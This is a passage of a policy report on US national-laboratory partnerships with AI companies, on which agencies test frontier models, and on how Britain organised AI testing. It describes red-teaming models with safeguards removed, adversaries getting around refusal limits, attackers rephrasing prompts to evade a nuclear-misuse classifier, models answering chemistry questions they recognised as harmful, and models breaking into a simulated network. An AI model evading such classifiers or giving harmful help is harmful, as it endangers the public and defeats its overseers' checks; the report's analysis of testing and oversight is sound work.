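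|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | First half of 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Nvidia, Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No date |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD, Oracle, HPE | AMD MI355X | Early 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD, HPE | AMD MI430X | Delivery in 2028 |

Oracle also agreed to give DOE immediate access to other AI computers while Argonne prepared its own, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. UChicago News' *Department of Energy announces partnership with Argonne, NVIDIA and Oracle* mentions three more Argonne systems from an existing partnership between Nvidia, HPE and the technology firm World Wide Technology.

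Discovery came from an open competition in which Oak Ridge asked companies for proposals in 2024. The agreements on Solstice and Lux do not appear to have followed a similar request for bids. Skipping that step can save a year or more, but without rival offers, outsiders cannot as easily judge whether DOE got a good deal or whether another company would have accepted a smaller share of the machine.

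Nvidia described the Solstice partnership as "including industry investments and use cases", which suggests that companies will run some of their own work on the computer. DOE does not appear to have published how much time they will get. Solstice is so large that even a 10% share would be equivalent to all of Equinox.

It is also unclear how much public money these machines will need, because the administration requested $1.2 billion for Equinox, Lux and Solstice only months after announcing that companies would invest in them. To compare the cost with that of buying the machines, Congress needs to see the whole agreement, including who pays the running costs.

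### Private data centres on DOE land

DOE also offers companies land. In April 2025 it identified 16 of its sites that might hold AI data centres and the power plants to supply them. That July, it chose four to offer to developers first: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina, Paducah in Kentucky and Idaho National Laboratory. Paducah used to enrich uranium, and Savannah River made plutonium and tritium for weapons.

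Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reported that DOE might choose developers by the end of 2025. In September 2025, DOE invited proposals for Idaho, Oak Ridge and Savannah River and left Paducah for later, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

About seven months after that date, on 20 July 2026, NNSA selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). Amentum proposes a one-gigawatt data centre and about two gigawatts of on-site generation, powered first by natural gas and later by nuclear. This should supply the data centre without raising other customers' bills and leave some electricity for the grid. Amentum still needs permits, safety and security reviews, and a final lease, so the project could change or fail.

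NNSA did not say that its scientists would get any of the computing, or name the company that would use it. Unless the lease reserves some capacity for the laboratories, they may benefit no more than they would from a data centre elsewhere. Even without a research benefit, DOE could justify the project as a way to earn rent, reuse industrial land or increase the country's supply of computing.

Amentum has been a partner in the company that treats Savannah River's liquid radioactive waste, so it knows the land well but has also had a financial relationship with DOE there. This overlap is a common problem at nuclear sites. Amentum's experience is useful in a developer, but officials should negotiate the lease separately from any decision about its clean-up work.

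### Safeguards in the Genesis order

The order that created the Genesis Mission requires partnerships to protect federal research and "maximize public benefit". In section 5(c), the White House gave the Energy Secretary four tasks:

- Write standard agreements for joint research, the use of data and the sharing of models.
- Set policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, and on trade secrets.
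- Apply strict, uniform rules on data access and cybersecurity to outside partners.
- Vet the people who seek access to the mission's resources.

The policy on inventions must cover those from AI-directed experiments. This is difficult because US law allows only humans to be named as inventors on a patent. If a model proposes a new alloy and robots make it, DOE and its partner need records of what their scientists contributed. Otherwise they could agree on who owns the alloy and then find that neither can patent it.

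The order sets deadlines for listing computers, data and scientific challenges, but none for these partnership rules. With much still undecided, Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* advised clients to watch for DOE's standard agreements. Another law firm, Carlton Fields, expected that companies would have to negotiate detailed terms on data, model sharing, liability and intellectual property.

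Little is public about how DOE has applied the safeguards. The best-documented precautions, at Los Alamos, came before the order and reflect older rules on nuclear secrecy. The Secretary's first annual report to the president, due on 24 November 2026, had to describe the scope and results of the partnerships. The order does not require DOE to publish the report, and no public version appears to have come out by early December.

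### Risks and conflicts of interest

Customers find out how much they depend on a supplier when they lose it. The February order gave laboratories six months to replace Claude, but customers who relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June lost access immediately. A laboratory can test its dependence in advance by switching an important task to a second company's model and recording how long the switch takes. DOE depends less on a single supplier for hardware, since Argonne and Los Alamos are getting Nvidia's chips while Oak Ridge and Livermore use AMD's.

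Companies may also profit from public data without giving much back. For example, a company might sell a model trained on a laboratory's measurements while university scientists still cannot get those measurements. Partners can avoid this by agreeing to publish the data. Los Alamos contributed software to a Meta-led project that simulated molecules on a huge scale, and in 2025 the partners publicly released more than 100 million of the resulting calculations. Meta benefited from the laboratories' expertise, and its competitors can use the results too.

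Joint projects also help companies identify scientists to hire. Laboratories could find out whether this is a serious problem by publishing how many AI specialists leave each year, where they go and how long their posts stay empty. Overall staff turnover would not reveal the loss of a few people who are hard to replace. Partnerships may persuade other scientists to stay, because they can use leading models and computers without moving to a company.

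Protecting secrets is harder when both partners have them. OpenAI does not want anyone to copy its model weights, and Los Alamos cannot let weapons data leave with an engineer or in a company's activity logs. The classified network helps protect both. A less obvious problem is that some results from open projects could also have military uses. Scientific American gives the example of particle accelerators, which can help researchers understand how particles behave inside a weapon.

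The hardest conflict arises when a laboratory depends on a company whose models it also examines. In 2024, while NNSA was testing whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could help someone misuse nuclear knowledge, Anthropic was working with Amazon to prepare the model for government use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive. There were good reasons for this secrecy, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the testers were too lenient.

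A scientist whose project needs a company's next model has a reason not to offend that company. Warning signs would include a manager who runs both the partnership and the tests, a company that can veto a report, and unfavourable findings that never reach another agency. The White House has a similar problem. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* in August that companies were helping the White House develop confidential safety measures while trying to keep their federal contracts.

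Complete separation would also have drawbacks. People who use a model every day learn where it fails, and weapons scientists are among the few who can recognise a dangerous answer. A laboratory could let them advise the testers but give the final judgment to staff whose budget and careers do not depend on the partnership. It could also reserve the right to send the full results to another agency without the company's approval.

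### Is partnership the only way to keep up?

A strong argument for partnerships is that they can save time. Oak Ridge asked for proposals for Discovery in 2024 and expected delivery in 2028. According to Vox, a supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts around three to five years, so a normal purchase can take about as long as the machine's useful life. Lux, by contrast, was supposed to arrive within months. A laboratory that insisted on owning and controlling everything would often work with old chips and weaker models, which might leave American weapons scientists behind foreign competitors.

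This is a good reason to work with companies, but not to accept every term they might want. A laboratory can insist on a fixed price and a copy of the model on its own computers, and keep a second supplier or an open model in reserve. In August 2026 DOE invited applications to its Genesis Open Models Initiative, which could give laboratories more open models.

Open models are usually some months behind the best commercial ones. That lag would be a serious drawback for a team trying to find software flaws before an attacker does, but it matters less for reading old test records or writing routine code. Los Alamos already accepts a delay in getting newer OpenAI models onto its classified network, but its scientists have used Venado more over time.

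## Deciding who tests frontier models: NIST, the NSA and the weapons laboratories

Companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, but they have a stake in the results, and most of their staff cannot see classified information about weapons or foreign hackers. When Microsoft agreed to government testing in May 2026, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, wrote that companies could not do national-security evaluations on their own, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The government therefore has to decide which agencies should do the work, and the candidates are NIST's testing centre (CAISI), the NSA and the weapons laboratories.

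| | CAISI at NIST | NSA | Weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Measurement and AI research | Hacking and computer defence | Nuclear weapons, with some chemistry and biology |
| Clearances | Can arrange classified tests with other agencies | Nearly all staff | Most weapons scientists |
| Independence | Exposed to pressure from the Commerce Department and the White House | Uses some of the models it would judge | Depend on some of the same companies for models |
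| Openness | Publishes methods and some results | Publishes very little | Cannot publish nuclear results |
| Trust of industry | Agreements with five leading developers | Companies cannot see the standard they have to meet | Close ties with a few partners |

### What a tester has to know

Which agency is best suited to test a model depends on the danger being tested for. Hacking is the easiest ability to check, because a model that attacks a practice network either gets in or fails, and a tester can see the result without a security clearance. The NSA's classified knowledge is still useful for deciding which attacks matter and judging how close a model comes to the skill of a foreign intelligence service.

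Chemistry is harder, because the same procedure can make a medicine or a poison. CAISI worked on this with Scale AI under a CRADA, and the government chose the subject. Experts selected the 600 questions in their benchmark, DualChem, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%, FedScoop reported. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Most of the chemistry is in published literature, so experts without security clearances can mark the answers.

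Nuclear weapons are different because the correct answers are secret, so only cleared people can mark the test.

### CAISI's history

The Commerce Department founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. By the end of that year, it had tested new models from both companies before release, together with Britain's institute, and published the results.

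The institute also set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), in November 2024 to bring in knowledge it lacked. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members, including the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and DOE with ten of its laboratories. Members develop tests, attack models together and assess risks in subjects from radiological security to conventional warfare. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

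TRAINS is a sensible way to pool expertise, since it lets a nuclear scientist and an NSA hacker examine the same model without changing employers. But a taskforce chaired by a small office cannot settle who makes the final decision about a dangerous model, and agencies began to fight over that in 2026.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI and gave it a new mission, but it continued to test models. The White House's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish its findings.

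On 5 May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, and someone who stole the model or got around the refusal could use that ability.

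The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website without explanation. By then CAISI was also struggling to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for four days in April before he was reportedly pushed out, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*).

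The centre has a good reputation despite this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of Washington's best technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. CAISI's funding is modest, at about $15 million for the year by Transformer's estimate. That consists of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The article also notes that neither the government nor the companies have to act on CAISI's findings.

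### A published evaluation: DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI publishes reports on Chinese models. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The testers chose the benchmarks before seeing the results and limited how much computing each model could use on the longer tasks. They also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they had set the model up properly.

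NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the model's scores, some of which appear here beside those of the best American model in the comparison.

| Benchmark | What the model does | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Solves competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers advanced science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes faults in real software | 74% | 81% |
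| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Works out abstract patterns | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrites programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves 285 hard hacking puzzles | 32% | 71% |

To combine such different tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

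1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI's software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight, and puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

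CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months. The model trailed the frontier most on the private tests and the hacking puzzles, possibly because DeepSeek's engineers had tuned it for familiar tests. But the mathematics scores were also too close to 100% to show much difference between good models. The hacking score is less certain because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the puzzles.

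CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek give some indication of how far it can resist political pressure. In September 2025, CAISI found that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less. NIST's announcement of the results quoted Lutnick near the top, declaring that "American AI dominates". In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of the seven benchmarks it compared. Politicians had framed the first report, but the testers were evidently still free to publish results that contradicted their message.

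### The June limits on publication

On 9 June 2026, Amrith Ramkumar reported in the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order. CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* is the best free account of Ramkumar's article.

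Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the two agencies work together and let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that published results help other researchers, and that the DeepSeek reports had warned American businesses away from unsafe software.

NIST's list of publications shows that CAISI continued to publish guidance and reports on Chinese models, although an Associated Press article in November said that it had stopped publishing its research. For instance, CAISI released NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) five weeks after the Journal's story. In that 21-page report, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model from six months earlier, and about four months behind in hacking. The pause seems to have mainly affected reviews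 of American companies' models.

Under such a ban, Americans can read a government comparison of a Chinese model with its rivals, but not what the same testers found when they removed the safeguards from the models that most American businesses use. It makes sense to keep some of those details secret, because criminals might learn from a report what to ask for. CAISI could still publish its methods and a general finding, as it did in 2024.

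The same Associated Press article, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously. Critics feared that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. An informal reporting line is a poor arrangement because, if somebody does change a finding, there may be no record of who did it.

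### How Executive Order 14409 works

In the spring of 2026 the White House was considering a much larger role for the military. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on a plan to have the Pentagon lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. Trump signed a milder order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a system whose steps appear in section 3 of the Federal Register text:

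1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability. They consult several White House officials and NIST.
2. The agencies decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building meets the definition.
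4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

NIST has a consulting role in building the system but is not listed among those the NSA's director must consult about the threshold. The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, so the public may have to wait longer.

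Early access could be valuable. A bank that can use a new model to look for flaws in its software a month before criminals get the model has time to fix them. Its competitors may reasonably ask why they were left out, and the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

The definition depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that was poor at breaking into computers but unusually good at designing toxins would not qualify, so the order does not replace CAISI's broader tests or the laboratories' nuclear tests.

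Developers take part voluntarily, and section 3(c) rules out using the system to require a licence or approval for new models. If the government has not finished its tests after 30 days, the developer can apparently go ahead. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raises this problem and questions whether the agencies have enough staff. CISA had lost a third of its workforce, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little experience with AI. The NSA is therefore the only one of the three with deep technical resources, although the order describes responsibility as shared.

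Another risk, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that agencies create an attractive target for spies when they collect details of unreleased models and software flaws in one place.

### An unpublished framework

A White House official said in early August that the framework was finished on time (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). The White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or the date testing would start (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

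The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November the cyber director's office declined to hand over key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The order requires the benchmark to be classified, but not the framework, which is an arrangement between the government and private companies. Publishing the framework's general rules would let outsiders check whether every developer gets the same treatment and would help small developers learn how to take part.

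### The government stops a model anyway

The first big test of the new policy came before the framework was in place. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to disable both models for everyone.

The apparent reason, according to the Brennan Center, was a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

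CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on its abilities. Transformer found that this work had little influence on the outcome. Several people with access to the president fought over the decision, and Bessent and the White House chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access.

The government did not technically break its promise about licensing, because Section 3(c) limits only what officials may do under that section, and the bureau relied on export law. But the government may stop a model whether its developer has declined the voluntary test, passed it or is still waiting for the result. Companies therefore have less reason to cooperate unless they believe a good result will protect them.

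Testing American models also doesn't address the risks from foreign ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, soon after the Anthropic dispute began. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms found it matched leading American models on tests of cyber investigation and finding flaws. That is a higher estimate than CAISI's, perhaps because the firms used different tests. Anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, so the useful response is to tell defenders quickly what it can do. CAISI is better suited to that than an agency that rarely publishes.

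### Why nuclear tests need cleared people

If a model describes how to shape a bomb part, an uncleared physicist can tell whether the answer contradicts textbooks, but not whether it matches a design that worked. The physicist might be alarmed by a confident but useless answer, or miss a short remark that solves a real problem.

Telling the company the result is also a problem. Confirming that a model's statement is correct may itself disclose a nuclear secret, because it shows which of many published guesses is right. Even a list of wrong answers reveals some information. The weapons laboratories therefore have to both grade the test and turn their secret judgement into advice that uncleared engineers can use.

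NNSA and Anthropic worked out one way to do this. After testing Claude in a secure environment for about a year, NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear matters might be dangerous, written so that it could be shared with Anthropic's staff without revealing classified details. Anthropic used the list to write several hundred artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. It should classify a student's question about how a reactor works as harmless, along with a patient's question about radiation treatment.

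Anthropic published the results in August 2025. In a test with more than 300 artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The company had already started running the classifier on some real conversations, where it flagged harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. It also flagged some harmless conversations after events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news. A further check, in which a model summarised and compared conversations, correctly classified these as harmless.

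This is a good use of the laboratories' knowledge, because it improves a commercial product without disclosing the secrets. But the published test measures only how well the classifier recognises the signs on NNSA's list in prompts that Anthropic wrote, not how well the list covers the ways a determined expert might ask. Attackers can also rephrase their prompts. If each of ten harmful prompts independently had a 94.8% chance of being caught, there would be a 41% chance that at least one got through, although the company would almost certainly notice some of the others. In practice, an attacker who finds one wording that works may be able to reuse it.

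### How many false alarms?

A popular model handles millions of conversations, almost all of them harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many of them, and a test of a few hundred prompts can miss it. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a test produces no errors in *n* attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The true rate of false alarms could therefore have been 1% even if all 300 prompts had been harmless, and some were not.

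Consider a made-up service with 10 million conversations a day, ten of which are real attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon. At the published detection rate, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. The share of its alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful (here, one in a million), *d* is the detection rate (0.948) and *f* is the rate of false alarms. The last column below assumes that a person needs two minutes to review each alarm.

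| Rate of false alarms | Harmless conversations flagged each day | Real cases among the alarms | Review time each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 1 in about 10,500 | 3,300 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in about 1,060 | 330 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in about 106 | 34 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in about 12 | 4 hours |

The workload in the top row would be unmanageable, but one person could handle the bottom row in a morning. The real false-alarm rate is probably well below 1%, because most people ask about recipes, homework or computer code, which the classifier should rarely confuse with bomb design. Anthropic deliberately used test prompts that were harder to classify than these everyday requests. Still, testers would need about 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms to show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than 1 in 100,000.

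The laboratories can describe what a dangerous question looks like, but only the company can measure how the classifier behaves with its customers, because NNSA does not have their conversations. A second automatic check, like the one Anthropic used, can also greatly reduce the number of false alarms that reviewers face. If it removed 99% of those in the table's second row, reviewers would face about 100 a day instead of 10,000.

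The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. A quick, private review is a small intrusion, but blocking the account or calling the police would be a serious one. Physicists, journalists and students would suffer most from mistakes.

### Should the NSA mark its own test?

At least two parties involved in the classifier can check each other. But the NSA's director both leads the process of choosing the standard under Executive Order 14409 and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody with the technical knowledge to catch a mistake.

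The NSA also has interests of its own. Some of its staff were using Mythos 5 before the dispute with Anthropic cut them off. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may value a model for the same ability that makes it dangerous, and want to keep the flaws it finds secret. The NSA would not necessarily lie about a result, but its judgement about when to tell others would benefit from a second opinion.

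Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint FFRDCs as independent assessors. Her candidates are a security centre at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre for communications and computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have secure facilities and experience in AI or cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the companies whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for the government. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

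The proposal deals well with dependence on developers but less well with dependence on the NSA. The Defense Department sponsors these centres, and Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage. But a centre may hesitate to tell an important customer that its test is wrong. The weapons laboratories are also FFRDCs, but DOE sponsors them, so Livermore or Sandia could check the NSA's work a little more independently. They would need to keep the checkers separate from colleagues who rely on the developers' models.

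Another assessor would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days. The assessor could examine the benchmark before anyone used it and then rescore a few models each year, rather than repeat every test.

There are good reasons for the present design. A published hacking test would quickly become useless, because developers could train their models on the questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI made a similar point about DualChem, whose questions stay private so that models cannot have seen them. A published list of failures might also help attackers. Someone also has to make the decisions. When the White House first responded to Mythos, seven officials took part in the discussions, according to a Politico report cited by Transformer, and none of them ran a testing laboratory. A single authority could have given Anthropic one answer and taken responsibility for it.

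These arguments support keeping the test questions secret and having one final decision-maker, but they do not require a secret method or an unchecked standard. CAISI already keeps the PortBench tasks private while publishing what they measure and how each model scored. Devin Lynch, a former official in the cyber director's office, told companies and agencies in May that CAISI should publish what it tests for, "not just who it's testing with." The NSA could do the same for hacking tests without revealing any of the questions.

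In the autumn, the White House instead gave the companies a larger role. It reached an agreement with six frontier developers and set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry it out. Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). This body could hire quickly and would know the models well, but it would still need the laboratories to grade the models' answers to nuclear questions and a public agency such as CAISI to test whether its members kept their promises.

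## How other governments have assigned the work

The United States gave most model testing to an office inside an old standards agency and left the rest to the NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Few countries could copy this, because few have such laboratories. Within a few years, Britain both founded a new unit inside a ministry and pressed an existing institute to turn towards defence. Canada, Japan and South Korea relied on existing research or technology bodies, France linked several agencies together, and China uses both old academies and new state laboratories.

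### Britain's new unit

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on large AI models, with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair that June. In November, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

British ministers could have given the work to an existing body. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had hacking expertise, and the Alan Turing Institute was already the national institute for AI. But GCHQ does most of its work in secret, and the Turing was a research charity with many unrelated projects. A new unit could hire people specifically for this work and had no existing projects to protect.

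The unit, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and says it was designed "like a startup in the government". It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. Its budget is nearly six times the estimate for CAISI, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. DSIT's annual report says the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by spring 2026.

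The institute was created without legislation. A British minister can set up a unit inside a department this way, and Parliament funds it by approving the department's budget. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he planned to legislate to make the institute independent of ministers and to turn companies' voluntary testing commitments into legal duties, but in December 2026 the institute was still part of DSIT.

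Kyle changed the institute's name in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". He said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the loss of work on bias. However, the renamed institute's purpose narrowed less than its new name suggests, because it still lists research on whether models behave as intended, whether people can control them, and how they might manipulate users.

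The institute has close links with the intelligence agencies. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a parliamentary answer in March 2026 that it works with "the national security community" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Staff at the institute can therefore get secret advice and still publish their own results.

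### A test that the models beat at once

The institute's work on hacking is one product of this arrangement. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive research. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network, with design help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the public on computer security. The experts followed good security practice and did not deliberately leave a way in.

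OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts. The fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may behave differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

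The results are good evidence of the institute's abilities as well as the models'. It obtained leading models from an American company with their safeguards off, tested them on a realistic network, and published the outcome. CAISI appears to have published nothing comparable on an American model since the White House limited its reports in June. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

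The test also had weaknesses. The setup error went unnoticed despite five months of work, and the institute had expected the network to resist attack for longer. Two models now beat it every time, so they can no longer be compared by success rate, although speed and cost might still separate them. Even with £66 million a year, a testing body can fall behind the models almost as soon as it finishes a test.

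### Turning the Alan Turing Institute towards defence

The UK government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science and added AI two years later. Its main subjects were health, environmental sustainability and national security. insideHPC's *Alan Turing Institute Hits the Ground Running for HPC & Data Science* lists a research partnership with GCHQ among the institute's first announcements. The institute later opened research centres on defence AI and on using AI to protect computer networks.

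In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the institute's chairman, Douglas Gurr, to demand a change of direction. He also wanted new leadership. UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025) quotes him as writing that defence and national security "should form a core" of the institute's activities. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that, according to the letter, current non-defence work "would need to be reoriented" to support the new focus. This was a much bigger demand than DOE faced with the human genome or exascale computing, because DOE's laboratories could take on the new work and keep most of the old.

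Kyle could not order the change, because the Turing is an independent charity. But most of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024 came from the government, which had also awarded it £100 million in core funding over five years, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* reports that Kyle made further investment depend on the institute carrying out his plan and said its long-term funding could be reviewed in 2026, but that he also said it should keep receiving the money it needed for the reforms.

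Some employees feared the institute would collapse anyway, and in August 2025 they complained anonymously to its regulator, the Charity Commission. BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* reports that they accused leaders of misusing public money and presiding over a culture of fear, and claimed that Kyle's letter had caused "a crisis in governance". The institute replied that an independent investigation of an earlier complaint had found no concerns.

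The Turing was in trouble before Kyle wrote, so Kyle's letter did not cause all the disruption that followed. A 2024 review found that the institute's governance needed to change, and 93 employees signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership at the end of that year. In April 2025 its chief scientist said that only 22 of its 104 projects would continue. About 50 of its more than 400 staff had received warnings of possible redundancy.

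Opinions outside the institute were also divided. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted the government to go further and see the institute "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). The head of the British branch of Palantir, which supplies software to the armed forces, supported the turn to defence, but critics told Times Higher Education that it would undermine Britain's ambitions in AI. In Parliament, Lord Vallance, the science minister, defended the change as a move away from "a broad portfolio of projects" (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

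The institute quickly yielded to government pressure, agreeing on 15 August to "step up" its defence work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned in September, and Kyle moved to another ministry the same month. Some employees said the rest of the leadership should go too, Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported. The institute closed, completed or spun out 78 projects and began a programme to protect energy, transport and other essential services from cyberattack.

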